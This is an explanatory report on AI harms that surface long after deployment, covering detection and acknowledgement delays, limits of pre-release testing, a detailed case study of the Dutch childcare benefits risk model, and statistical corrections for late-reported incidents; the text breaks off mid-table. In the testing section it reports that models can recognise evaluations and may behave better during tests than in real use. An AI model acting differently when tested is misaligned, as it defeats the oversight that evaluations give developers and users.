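# AI harms discovered long after deployment

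## What it means for an AI harm to surface late

A late-surfacing harm is one that people recognise as caused by an AI system only months or years after the system went into use. The system may be a chatbot with millions of users or a short formula that ranks applicants for housing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with the model's capability. Many of the harms involved single-purpose systems.

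The obvious response to a harmful system is to switch it off. If the harm is discovered years after deployment, how much this can still achieve depends on how long the harm has been going on and what kind of harm it is.

### From deployment to repair

In an invented case, a letting agency starts using a program in January 2020 to score people who apply for flats. In March the program confuses a reliable tenant with a namesake who owes rent, and the agency turns her away. More mix-ups follow. In September 2022 a tenants' association compares several dozen refusals and traces them to the program. The agency disputes this until June 2023, then accepts it and switches the program off in July. No one starts looking for the people the agency wrongly refused until after the program is switched off.

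Three delays separated deployment from acknowledgement in this case. The onset delay, from deployment to the first harm, was two months. The detection lag, from the first harm until someone attributed it to the system, was thirty months. The acknowledgement lag, from that attribution until the operator accepted that the system was at fault, was another nine months. Stopping and repairing the system come after acknowledgement.

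The steps between discovering a harm and stopping it don't always happen in order. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, reconstructed the history of 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, 24 of which had gone out of use in at least one place by the time of writing. They sorted the events into six phases (discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death) and found that campaigns often moved back and forth among them. A court can also order an operator to stop using a system while the operator still denies any fault, so acknowledgement comes after the stop or not at all. The study's sample includes only cases in which somebody campaigned and left enough of a public record to study, so it leans towards harms that people discovered.

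### Who can shorten each delay

A shorter onset delay doesn't in itself benefit anyone, because it only means the first victim is harmed sooner. Developers, operators and outside testers can use the delay to find the defect before it hurts anyone. An operator can also deliberately bring the first failure forward by testing the system intensively with a small group of users before opening it to everyone, so that the failure affects few people.

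How long a harm goes undetected depends mostly on the operator. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) notes that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release, and proposes that governments set up channels for developers and users to report failures, like those in other industries. Many operators do not monitor their systems for harm. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan for surveillance after deployment.

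Looking for harm does not always reveal it, though. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 publicly documented incidents as silent, meaning that no alarm went off and people found the failure through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The sample is small and selective, so the proportion is weak evidence of how common silent failures are. According to Bajaj, in some cases a known kind of monitor would have caught the failure, but the operator had not installed it. In others, no signal from the system reveals the failure, so someone has to gather fresh evidence. Outsiders can sometimes do this. Johnson and colleagues describe how a non-profit organisation in Spain telephoned women whom the police had assessed with a risk algorithm for gender-based violence and asked what had happened to them. But outsiders must first know that a system exists, and Pittsburgh tried out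 a predictive policing algorithm for more than a year before the public heard of it.

Only the operator can end the acknowledgement lag, although others can press it to act sooner. Some owners in the 40 cases took years to respond to their critics. Publicity helped shorten the lag. Oregon's Department of Human Services, for example, halted a four-year-old pilot for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after an Associated Press story about it. When critics had to rely on courts or regulators to force a withdrawal, the decision took much longer, often several years. Companies seem to rarely admit incidents voluntarily, at least to investors. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator and found that the companies had reported 33 of them. A company may know about an incident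 and judge it too small to interest shareholders, so this figure doesn't show how many incidents the companies knew about.

### Four situations that look alike from outside

A latent flaw is a defect that exists in a system or its output but has not yet hurt anyone. Suppose a hospital's dosing program miscalculates for infants under two kilograms, but the hospital has not yet treated an infant that small. The onset delay has not ended, and correcting the program now would prevent all of the harm.

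Other harms take time to develop. A homework app gives pupils the answer as soon as they hesitate. Every lesson goes smoothly, but two years later the pupils cannot work through a problem alone. The cause was present from the first day, but there was little damage to measure until much later. Public records are a poor guide to these harms. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes that both incident databases it uses define an incident as a single event, which leaves out most gradual harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the same warning about its own count, because dependency on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report.

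A harm can also occur immediately but go unnoticed. For example, a recruitment program might mark down everyone who has taken a career break. Each of these applicants misses out on a job right away, but they get the same letter as every other rejected applicant and have no reason to compare their rejections.

An organisation may also know about a harm and deny it. For example, an insurer's analysts might find that its claims model underpays older customers, and its managers might file the memo and keep telling complainants that the model is accurate. The detection lag ends when the analysts attribute the harm to the model, and the acknowledgement lag begins, but customers cannot tell this apart from a harm that nobody has noticed. A denial does not prove that the organisation knew about the harm. When an Instagram user described a harmful exchange with Tessa, a chatbot run by the US National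 Eating Disorders Association, a vice-president of the association commented that the user was lying, then deleted and retracted the comment after other users protested. Johnson and colleagues found this sequence of denial and retraction in many of their cases. The sequence is equally consistent with concealment and a failure to check.

### Why testing before release misses such harms

Developers catch many problems by testing AI systems before release. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that such tests cannot reveal every way a system will fail, and that scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) do not reliably predict behaviour in real use.

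A harm can surface late because it is too rare to show up reliably in testing. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n test conversations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations and a test that covers 1 million. The test would have just under a 10 per cent chance of catching the failure. A 95 per cent chance would require about 30 million conversations, and a service that handles 100 million would have about ten such failures on average. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, partly address this problem for bad behaviours that the tester has named in advance. They estimate how likely each test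 query is to produce the behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of those probabilities to forecast for up to a thousand times as many queries as they tested.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that nobody has thought of by estimating the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that no earlier session has shown. The procedure recalculates an upper limit on that chance after every session, and the developer stops testing once the limit drops below a chosen threshold. On records of real work by coding agents, which are AI programs that write and change software, the limit took 3,045 sessions on average to fall below 10 per cent. When an automated judge did most of the labelling, the number of sessions that needed a careful label fell to 896, but the total number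 of sessions rose to 8,943. Ten per cent is a loose standard for a product in daily use. The calculation also ignores how much harm a failure would do, and Li and colleagues concede that no amount of sampling can bound the expected damage if an event too unlikely to detect can do unlimited harm.

The context in which a system is used is harder to sample than conversations are. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), after release the incoming data shift, users adapt to the outputs, and people find unplanned uses. Tests also tend to be recognisable. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort records into real use and evaluation, it recognised at least 98.9 per cent of the traditional test records in every category and mistook only about 5 per cent of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better during tests than in real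 use.

One way to predict such harms before release is to take real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off before a reply, and have the unreleased model write that reply. Where the frequency of a misbehaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. That improvement weakens any claim that harms after release are unforeseeable. But the method underestimated how often one behaviour would occur by a factor of 21, and its forecasts hold only as long as people use the new model much as they used the old one.

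Pre-release testing also grades one reply at a time, and some harms contain no bad reply. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every answer is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the user may find other explanations harder to consider. The paper offers this as an illustration and does not show that it happens, but its explanation of why such a harm would be hard to detect is persuasive. A gradual change leaves no single failure to inspect, the user's own circumstances might explain it just as well, and researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period before they can measure anything. The biased recruitment program poses a milder version of the same problem. A tester cannot detect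 the bias from one rejection, but could find it even before release by comparing thousands of rejections by career history, if someone thinks to make that comparison.

For some systems, the evidence of harm does not yet exist at release. If a program predicts whether a patient will relapse within five years, nobody can check today's predictions for five years. The procedure of Li, Hays and colleagues works only if each output contains enough information to show whether it is a failure. Where it doesn't, a million more sessions would not help. Developers can try the program on old patients whose outcomes they know, but they must assume that new patients resemble old ones and that doctors will not treat people differently because of the score. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that harms which accumulate over months, such as emotional dependency or the loss of a skill, are undetectable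 in principle by static checks of content before release. That seems right for static checks, but a developer could still delay release by two years to run a trial.

### What a shutdown capability can and cannot reach

A shutdown capability is the technical and legal power to make a deployed AI system stop producing outputs. The technical part may be as simple as turning off a server. The legal part is the authority to order the shutdown, which usually belongs to the operator and sometimes to a public body. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Those who have this authority do not necessarily have a legal duty to use it.

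Switching off an AI system affects only its future outputs. When the letting agency switches its program off in July 2023, it protects the people who apply in August but does nothing for those it refused over the previous forty months. Switching off is enough for the hospital, because the flaw in its system is still latent. It does much less for the pupils with the homework app, because some of the damage may appear only after the app is gone.

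An AI system's past outputs can also keep causing harm after it is withdrawn. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations treat withdrawal as a technical shutdown, although the system's scores and labels stay in their records and feed later decisions. The evidence is thin in places, and Frimpong admits this of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, since no independent account exists of what happened to recruitment afterwards. The evidence is stronger in the Dutch case, where a tax authority wrongly accused families of fraud and many were still waiting for redress after the risk model was withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an algorithm was withdrawn after deployment, its owner never reviewed the earlier decisions. As far as they could tell, employers did not re-read the rejected résumés, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations.

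After protests in 2020, exam boards withdrew every British A-level grade that an algorithm had assigned and replaced it with one based on teachers' assessments. This was about as favourable a case for undoing a harm as one could ask for, since the objections came quickly and the boards knew every candidate. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, carried out 47 interviews about what followed in Bangladesh, where students sit the same exams, and found that removing the algorithm had not undone its effects on students, teachers and parents.

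## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused about 26,000 parents of deliberate fraud from 2012 to 2018, according to *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023), and in many cases it demanded tens of thousands of euros back. For most of that period, an algorithm chose which applications the authority's staff should check. Parents who lost their childcare benefits spent years objecting before the State conceded that it had wronged them. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In November 2026, a court was still working out what the State owed to the children of one victim.

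### A small error and a full repayment

The Netherlands introduced the childcare benefit in 2005 and put the tax authority in charge of it. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a study of the algorithm and the policy around it, the State reimburses up to 96 per cent of childcare costs for low-income families and a third for high-income families. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement afterwards, so even a family that has done everything right may have to return some money.

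Benefit fraud had been an issue in Dutch politics since the 1980s. From 2011 the government enforced the childcare rules increasingly harshly and left officials little room to consider a family's circumstances. The authority could take back all the benefit it had paid and stop future payments if a signature was missing from the nursery contract, or if a parent paid their share of the costs late or not in full.

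The poorest families tended to face the largest demands because they received the largest benefits. Suppose a mother on a low income has childcare costs of €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €11,520, and she pays the nursery only €400 of the remaining €480. A proportionate correction would be limited to the missing €80. Under the authority's approach, she could lose the whole €11,520, or €34,560 if she made the same mistake three years running. A rich family with the same costs and the same €80 error would have received about €4,000 a year and could lose no more than that.

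Another rule made these debts much harder to pay off. Once officials had labelled a parent a fraudster, the authority automatically added a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" if the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000 in total. A parent with that finding could not repay in instalments. The authority used the €3,000 threshold simply to process thousands of payment-plan requests faster. The mother in the example would have passed both limits in her first year.

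The authority also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its own costs. Amnesty International argues that this rewarded staff for seizing as much as possible, whether or not the accusations were true.

### How the model scored applications

In April 2013 the authority began using its risk classification model. Each month, shortly before payments went out, the model scored new applications and changes to existing ones for both childcare benefit and rent benefit. Its official purpose was to protect applicants from mistakes and prevent improper use, and the authority avoided the word "fraud". Amnesty International still treats it as fraud monitoring, because the authority's policy documents from 2016 describe such supervision as a way to catch errors and abuse early.

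The arithmetic was simple. There were several dozen risk factors, and an application collected points for each one it met. If xᵢ is 1 when the application meets factor i and 0 when it does not, and wᵢ is the number of points for that factor, the risk score is

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Analysts and enforcement staff drew on experience to choose candidate factors for the model. The model calculated the weights from past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect, and it kept recalculating those weights. The more a new application resembled earlier ones classed as incorrect, the higher it scored.

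A high score therefore meant only a resemblance to past errors, which did not prove an error, let alone fraud. The scores also depended on whom officials had checked before. If officials had checked one group of parents more closely, they would have found more of that group's mistakes, and the model would have flagged more parents from that group for them to check. This follows from how the model learned, but it is uncertain how much it distorted the Dutch scores.

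One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores. When Amnesty International put this to the government in August 2021, the government replied that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That is hard to accept, since citizenship changed the score. The finance ministry had a better point when it told parliament that a lack of Dutch citizenship could never get an application selected on its own. But it could still decide the outcome when added to other factors. If the cut-off were 50 points and foreign citizenship added 10, the model would select a foreign applicant who had 45 points from other factors, but not a Dutch applicant with the same 45. The authority used the citizenship factor until 2018 and kept the model running after that.

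The authority approved applications with low scores automatically. It sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review and immediately suspended the family's payments. The official could see the model's score but not the reasons for it. Officials usually asked parents for more evidence, but parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. The official could then label a parent a fraudster for even a trivial error.

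Staff also selected people by nationality without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

### From the first warnings to the resignation

The harm to families became known long before the model did. In 2016 and 2017, four public advisory bodies, including the Court of Audit and the National Ombudsman, warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly put people into serious financial trouble. In August 2017, the Ombudsman published an investigation into the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families who received childcare benefit. The wider public learned of the scandal in 2018. An advisory committee on the benefits system published a critical interim report in November 2019 and its final report in March 2020.

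The authority retired the model for reasons largely unrelated to this. It stopped running the model in November 2019 because complaints and objections were increasing and it needed its reviewers to handle them. In July 2020 managers shut the model down permanently on the ground that it did not comply with EU data protection law.

That same month the Dutch Data Protection Authority published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation of how the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in the model and in searches by staff. Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in July, and in December the committee concluded that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In its response to the inquiry, it admitted that the tax authority had been more likely to investigate parents with a foreign or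 second nationality.

Outsiders still knew little about how the model worked. The government did not release its internal documents on the model until November 2021, when the model had been out of use for two years. The documents, listed in Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021), included a working description for staff from March 2014.

### How long each delay lasted

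These dates allow a rough measurement of the three delays.

| Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset delay | First run, April 2013 | First wrongful suspension of payments, probably the same month | Under a month |
| Detection lag | April 2013 | Data Protection Authority's report, July 2020 | 7 years 3 months |
| Acknowledgement lag | July 2020 | Cabinet's admission, January 2021 | 6 months |

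The onset delay is an inference. Benefits were suspended as soon as a family was selected, so the first monthly run could already have cut off one that had done nothing wrong.

The detection lag depends on which harm is meant. By August 2017 at the latest, four years and four months after the model's first run, the Ombudsman had established that the authority was treating families too harshly. But the harm counts as detected only when someone traces it to the system, and the best candidate for that moment is the Data Protection Authority's report of July 2020. Amnesty International drew most of its description of the model from that report. Even this date may be too early, because the investigation covered the use of personal data and not what had happened to the families. In October 2021 Amnesty International still called the model an underreported part of the scandal.

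Six months is also a low estimate of the acknowledgement lag. The cabinet's admission in January 2021 concerned the people the authority had investigated, and in August the government was still denying that nationality had been a risk factor in the model. In letters to parliament in November and December 2021, the ministry explained how citizenship had entered the scores and accepted that foreign applicants had a greater chance of manual review. If the lag ended then, it lasted sixteen months.

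On either count, the authority stopped using the model before anyone had publicly traced harm to it. By then it had run the model about eighty times, once a month. It could have stopped at any time, and eventually did so because it was short of staff.

### How much of the harm came from the model

Some accounts treat the algorithm as central to the scandal. Bouwmeester, for example, describes an anti-fraud policy "based on a risk-detection algorithm" that wrongly treated thousands of people as frauds. But Amnesty International, one of the model's harshest critics, calls it a "small but important" aspect of the scandal, and there is a good case that its role was small.

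The model only selected which parents to check. Families were ruined by the repayment demands that could follow, which came from the rules and from officials' decisions. Without the model, the same reviewers would have picked other files, at random or on a hunch, and applied the same rules. The number of checks seems to have depended on how many reviewers the authority had, since it stopped using the model when it needed those reviewers elsewhere. A more accurate model might even have done more harm, because every parent it selected would have made a real mistake in their paperwork, and the authority could demand repayment of the whole benefit over a small mistake.

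The dates also support this conclusion. Harsh enforcement began in 2011, and Bouwmeester says the wrongful fraud labels began in 2012, before the model was first run. Some victims, such as the applicants with Ghanaian nationality, came under suspicion through searches that staff carried out themselves.

Similar harms have occurred elsewhere without a risk score. Norway's welfare administration misapplied European law on benefits from at least 2012 to 2019. It wrongly demanded at least 2,400 repayments, and courts convicted about 80 people of fraud they had not committed. In Ireland, the State unlawfully charged elderly people for their care for nearly three decades. Bouwmeester compares these cases with others in which automation was central, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme, which calculated false debts for about 470,000 people. He argues that in all of these cases parliaments and courts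 failed to restrain the executive, and that this weakness helps to explain both how the Dutch scandal arose and why it went on for so long.

A lottery might have ruined as many families, but it would have ruined different ones. Every month, the model gave the foreign applicant with 45 points in the earlier example a higher chance of a check than her Dutch neighbour, whereas a lottery would have given them the same chance. Amnesty International is right to treat that as a harm in itself, separate from the financial loss. The model also suspended payments before any human had found a fault, and it gave officials suspicions they had no means of testing. An official who receives a file marked as high-risk, with no reason given, may well keep looking until they find something, though this effect would be difficult to measure.

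This evidence suggests that the model partly determined who was harmed but had rather little effect on how badly. If someone had discovered the citizenship factor in 2014 and got the model switched off, many foreign parents would have avoided a check, but the authority could still have reclaimed a year's benefit over €80.

### What the stop left behind

When the tax authority stopped using the model, it did not cancel families' debts. By then, families had gone bankrupt or lost their homes, and Amnesty International also describes unemployment, mental illness and divorce. In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent the authority had wrongly accused. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, and 19,000 had received that sum or more.

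Those first payments came to at least €570 million. The total cost of redress will be higher, but nobody can determine it yet because many parents have losses beyond the standard payment and are still waiting for a settlement. By 1 June 2026, more than 20,000 had applied for compensation for these further losses, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from Sandra Palmen, the state secretary responsible for redress. She expected the number to reach about 26,000. She also rejected a newspaper's claim that 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to.

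The committee that originally assessed further damage would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, so the ministry moved parents to two faster routes. Parents can report their losses through the ministry's online desk, MijnHerstel, or tell their story to SGH, a foundation that uses it to calculate a sum. The cabinet aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027. In the first half-year, about 2,300 parents registered with MijnHerstel, but only about 75 signed a settlement. On 3 June 2026 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, found that fines for late decisions no longer gave the authorities an effective incentive to decide on time.

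In September the ministry published its *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the progress report for the first half of the year. By then it had completed nearly all the assessments of whether a parent was a victim, and it reported that settlements through MijnHerstel were accelerating. But four out of five parents were choosing SGH, where an offer takes about three times as long. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) cites Palmen's letter to parliament, according to which SGH was completing about 300 claims a month and would need at least 675 to keep the target within reach. At the higher rate, SGH would complete roughly 10,000 claims by the end of 2027, but at 300 a month that would take until the middle of 2029, almost ten years after the model's last run. Palmen set up a task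 force to speed up the work.

The rules for redress are still changing. In October 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that spells out the steps and deadlines for municipal support and gives parents abroad the same terms as parents in the Netherlands (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

Between 2015 and 2022 the authorities took more than 2,000 children of affected parents into care, and nearly 650 of them were still living away from home at the end of June 2022, according to Statistics Netherlands figures quoted in Dagblad010's *Kinderen toeslagenouders willen onderzoek naar uithuisplaatsing* (2026). The figures do not show how many of the children would have stayed at home if their parents had not been in debt. In September 2026 a group of the children, supported by more than 300 others, asked parliament for an independent investigation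 into what had led to each removal.

EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported on 10 September that the government had postponed its promised review of the files of all these removals. The programme spoke to a family whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had recently come home from foster care. Two weeks later the cabinet announced that it would reopen files at the request of parents or children, starting with a limited number, and apologise to the children in January 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026), the cabinet had first announced its intention to apologise more than a year earlier. A review may still allow some children to return home, and it can give those who have since grown up an explanation and perhaps some recognition.

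### The court ruling of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague published a ruling that the State is liable for harm to the children of one victim. The mother had received childcare benefit for eleven years. *Rechter oordeelt* (van Arendonk, 2026) reports that the State reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight years and that she lost her home twice. The State had already accepted liability to the mother, but argued that it owed the children nothing more because they had received payments under a scheme for victims' children. Two of them had received €8,000 each and the third €6,000.

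Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden* contains the court's own explanation. The court agreed with the State that liability to the mother did not automatically extend to her children, because the rules the State had broken exist to protect the parent who applies for the benefit. But the State also had an unwritten duty of care, and under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child it must weigh a child's interests in every decision that affects the child. These children depended on the family's income. The authority had deducted its claims from new childcare payments and other benefits, including those for rent and healthcare, so each demand left the family less able to meet the next. The court held that the State could have foreseen severe financial hardship and had given too little weight to the children's interests.

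The risk model plays no part in this reasoning. The reclaims concerned 2007 and 2011 to 2017, so the trouble began well before the model existed. Shutting the model down earlier would probably have changed little for this family, who needed someone to stop the reclaims.

The court stressed that the case was exceptional because of the large sums and many years involved, and that other victims' children cannot assume the State is also liable to them. The ruling's wider effect is still open. On 3 December, three members of parliament, van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), submitted questions about the ruling to the state secretary in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

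The court has not yet awarded the children any money. Their mother received almost €200,000 in compensation and had to spend all of it on her debts. The court does not have enough information to decide what the children lost, and it has urged both sides to look for a settlement. According to van Arendonk, it also saw signs that other problems in the family had done harm. Someone will have to separate the effects of those problems from those of the reclaims, the earliest of which was for the 2007 benefit.

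## How long discovery takes and how the delay is measured

In the Dutch case, more than seven years passed before anyone publicly traced harm to the tax authority's model. A scandal that brought down a government is a poor guide to how long discovery usually takes, so researchers use public databases of AI incidents, which draw mostly on news stories. In a recent study of 9,001 incidents, the typical gap between the start of a harm and the date the database gives for it was about four months. The true figure is almost certainly higher, because the databases include only harms that somebody has already found.

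### The dates a measurement needs

A full measurement needs four dates: when the system went into use, when it first harmed someone, when somebody first reported the harm, and when the harm entered a database. The invented letting agency deployed its program in January 2020 and wrongly refused its first tenant that March. Suppose the tenants' association works out what has happened in September 2022, a newspaper covers the story in October, and a database adds it in January 2023. The newspaper story appears 33 months after deployment and 31 months after the first harm, and the database entry follows three months later. A researcher could call any of these gaps a reporting delay, but only a measurement that starts in March 2020 shows how long the agency wrongly refused people before anyone noticed.

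Databases often lack the dates needed to measure the delay. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the date field in the AI Incident Database holds an approximate date of occurrence. One date is enough for a car crash, but when a harm goes on for years, an editor has to choose between the day it began, the day it was worst and the day it was first reported.

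Official forms may improve how the delay is measured. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Commission's reporting template has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident. But the Commission does not define these terms. The end could be the day the company fixed the system, the day the harm stopped or the day the victims received redress. In the Dutch case, the fix and the redress are years apart. The template also leaves unclear how precise a date must be and how to mark an estimate. None of the three dates is the date of deployment, so they cannot show the onset delay.

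### About four months in the typical recorded case

In their study of 9,001 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with company filings. They combined the AI Incident Database with two similar collections, the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the OECD, and merged duplicate entries. The incidents run from January 2016 to September 2026, and about two thirds come only from the OECD's monitor.

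The language model Claude Opus 5.5 read every record and the articles cited in it, then assigned labels using a codebook that the researchers had written beforehand, with a supporting quotation for each label. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently coded a tenth of the incidents, and the researchers settled disagreements by hand. On a sample of 100 incidents, the larger model's agreement with a human coder was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is very good, but it concerns labels such as the type of risk and the company involved. The methods section gives no such figure for the start dates, which any measure of delay depends on.

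The records gave a start date for 4,276 incidents, a little under half. Where both dates were known, the database date came a median of 117 days after the start. A quarter of these incidents had a gap of five days or less, and another quarter had a gap of 485 days or more. The incidents probably fall into two rather different groups. A chatbot that insults a student can be in the news within days, while a flaw in a scoring system may not be found until an outside audit years later.

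The figure of 117 days could be too high or too low. If a source gave only the month or year in which a harm began, Allmendinger and colleagues used the first day of that period, which can lengthen the gap by up to a year. They ended the gap at the date under which a database lists the incident. In the AI Incident Database, that date may already be an editor's estimate of when the harm happened, which would make the gap shorter than the time to discovery. Incidents without a start date are a further problem, since the start of a harm that built up slowly is presumably harder to date.

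The choice of date can also change a study's conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues studied whether companies had warned investors about a type of harm before it occurred. When they dated every incident by its database date, 106 incidents previously counted as unannounced appeared to follow a warning, because the company had published the warning after the harm began but before the database date.

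### Self-driving cars as a test case

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an average reporting delay of 170 days for 75 incidents involving self-driving cars between July 2014 and February 2025. The curve fitted to the delays has a median of about 17 days, so most reports came quickly and a few very late ones pulled up the average. The 75 incidents had 565 news reports in total. If the average covers all of these, and not just the first report of each incident, later coverage of old crashes would also have raised it.

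These delays are a poor measure of how long a harm can go unnoticed. When a self-driving car hits something, the company usually knows almost at once, so the delay is mostly the time journalists took to write about it.

For self-driving cars, the AI Incident Database can be checked against official records, because California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to report every collision within ten days. From 2019 onwards, the database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). Abraham and colleagues shifted one series against the other by up to six months, in case the database was merely late, but no shift produced a statistically significant match. Most of the missing collisions therefore seem never to have entered the database. The database also includes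 incidents outside California, but this difference in coverage cannot explain why it has so many fewer.

The trend in the incident database could even be the opposite of the real one. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian, and its collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. The database showed a rise over the same period because the press was writing so much about Cruise.

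### Correcting recent counts

Even a good database looks incomplete for the last few months, because some reports have yet to arrive. Epidemiologists have the same problem with new infections and correct for it with a method called nowcasting. They use past delays to estimate what share of cases normally reaches the record within a given time, then scale up the recent count. If n incidents from a given month are in the record so far, and F is the share that normally arrives by this point, the estimate for that month is

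N = n / F.

Suppose 40 per cent of incidents normally enter the record within a month. If the record now contains six incidents from last month, the estimated total for that month is 6 / 0.4 = 15, so nine reports are probably still to come.

Abraham and colleagues applied this correction to the last six months of their data on cars and the last four months of a second set, 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). They treated earlier months as complete. In the deepfake data, they multiplied the most recent month's count by as much as five.

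That method is a reasonable way to remove a false drop at the end of a graph, but it does little to account for harms that surface late. Before estimating the delays, Abraham and colleagues discarded as invalid any that were negative or longer than five years, which together made up 8 to 13 per cent of records. Some very long delays are surely typing errors, but the same rule would have excluded the Dutch case. The six-month limit is also rather short, since their fitted curve implies that about 18 per cent of reports on self-driving cars arrive later than that.

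In the deepfake data, incidents from before 2019 often took several years to come to light, whereas the median delay for those after 2021 was one day. Some of this drop may be real, because far more people now know what a deepfake is. But the data end in September 2025, which can make recent delays look shorter than they are. An incident from January 2024, for example, could be included only if someone found it within 21 months.

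### Why recorded delays are too short

Statisticians call this problem right truncation. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) explains it with deaths from COVID-19. If a study includes only people who had died by 5 April 2020, anyone in it whose symptoms began on 31 March must have died within five days. Patients who fell ill on the same day and died three weeks later are missing, so the disease appears to kill faster than it does.

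An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 1,000 harms begin on the same day and that the true detection lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five years. This means that a harm nobody has found yet is equally likely to surface in any month, however old it is. If the mean is μ and researchers look back after τ years, the share of harms found by then is

1 − e^(−τ/μ),

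and the average lag among those found is

μ − τ / (e^(τ/μ) − 1).

After three years, people have found 45 per cent of the harms, and the average lag for those harms is about 1.35 years. A researcher who averaged only the known cases would report little more than a quarter of the true average lag. The error shrinks slowly over time.

| Years since the harms began | Share found | Average lag of those found |
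|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0.48 years |
| 3 | 45% | 1.35 years |
| 5 | 63% | 2.09 years |
| 10 | 86% | 3.43 years |
| 20 | 98% | 4.63 years |

The bias is worse when cases are increasing, because a larger share of them is recent and has had little time to show a long delay. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that ignoring truncation can understate the average delay by up to half in a fast-growing epidemic. It also gives an example from early 2020, when the average time from infection with COVID-19 to symptoms was estimated at 3.49 days without a correction and 4.69 days with one. The uncorrected figure would have supported a quarantine of 10 days instead of 14. Recorded AI incidents have also been rising, and detection lags can last years, so the bias in AI data could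 easily be larger.

### What survival analysis can recover

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. It copes well with unfinished cases as long as researchers know that the cases exist. If they had a list of all 1,000 harms in the example, they could enter the 549 undiscovered ones as lags of more than three years and estimate the early part of the distribution without bias. But nobody has a list of undiscovered harms. (The same gap affects studies of how long flaws survive in code.)

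There is a way to correct the bias using only the cases that people have found, which Seaman and colleagues describe as the usual survival estimate run backwards in time. It starts from the longest delay and, at each step, compares only those harms that are old enough to have shown the delay in question. Suppose that a database at the end of 2025 contains these 400 invented incidents:

| Harm began in | Found the same year | Found one year later | Found two years later |
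|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
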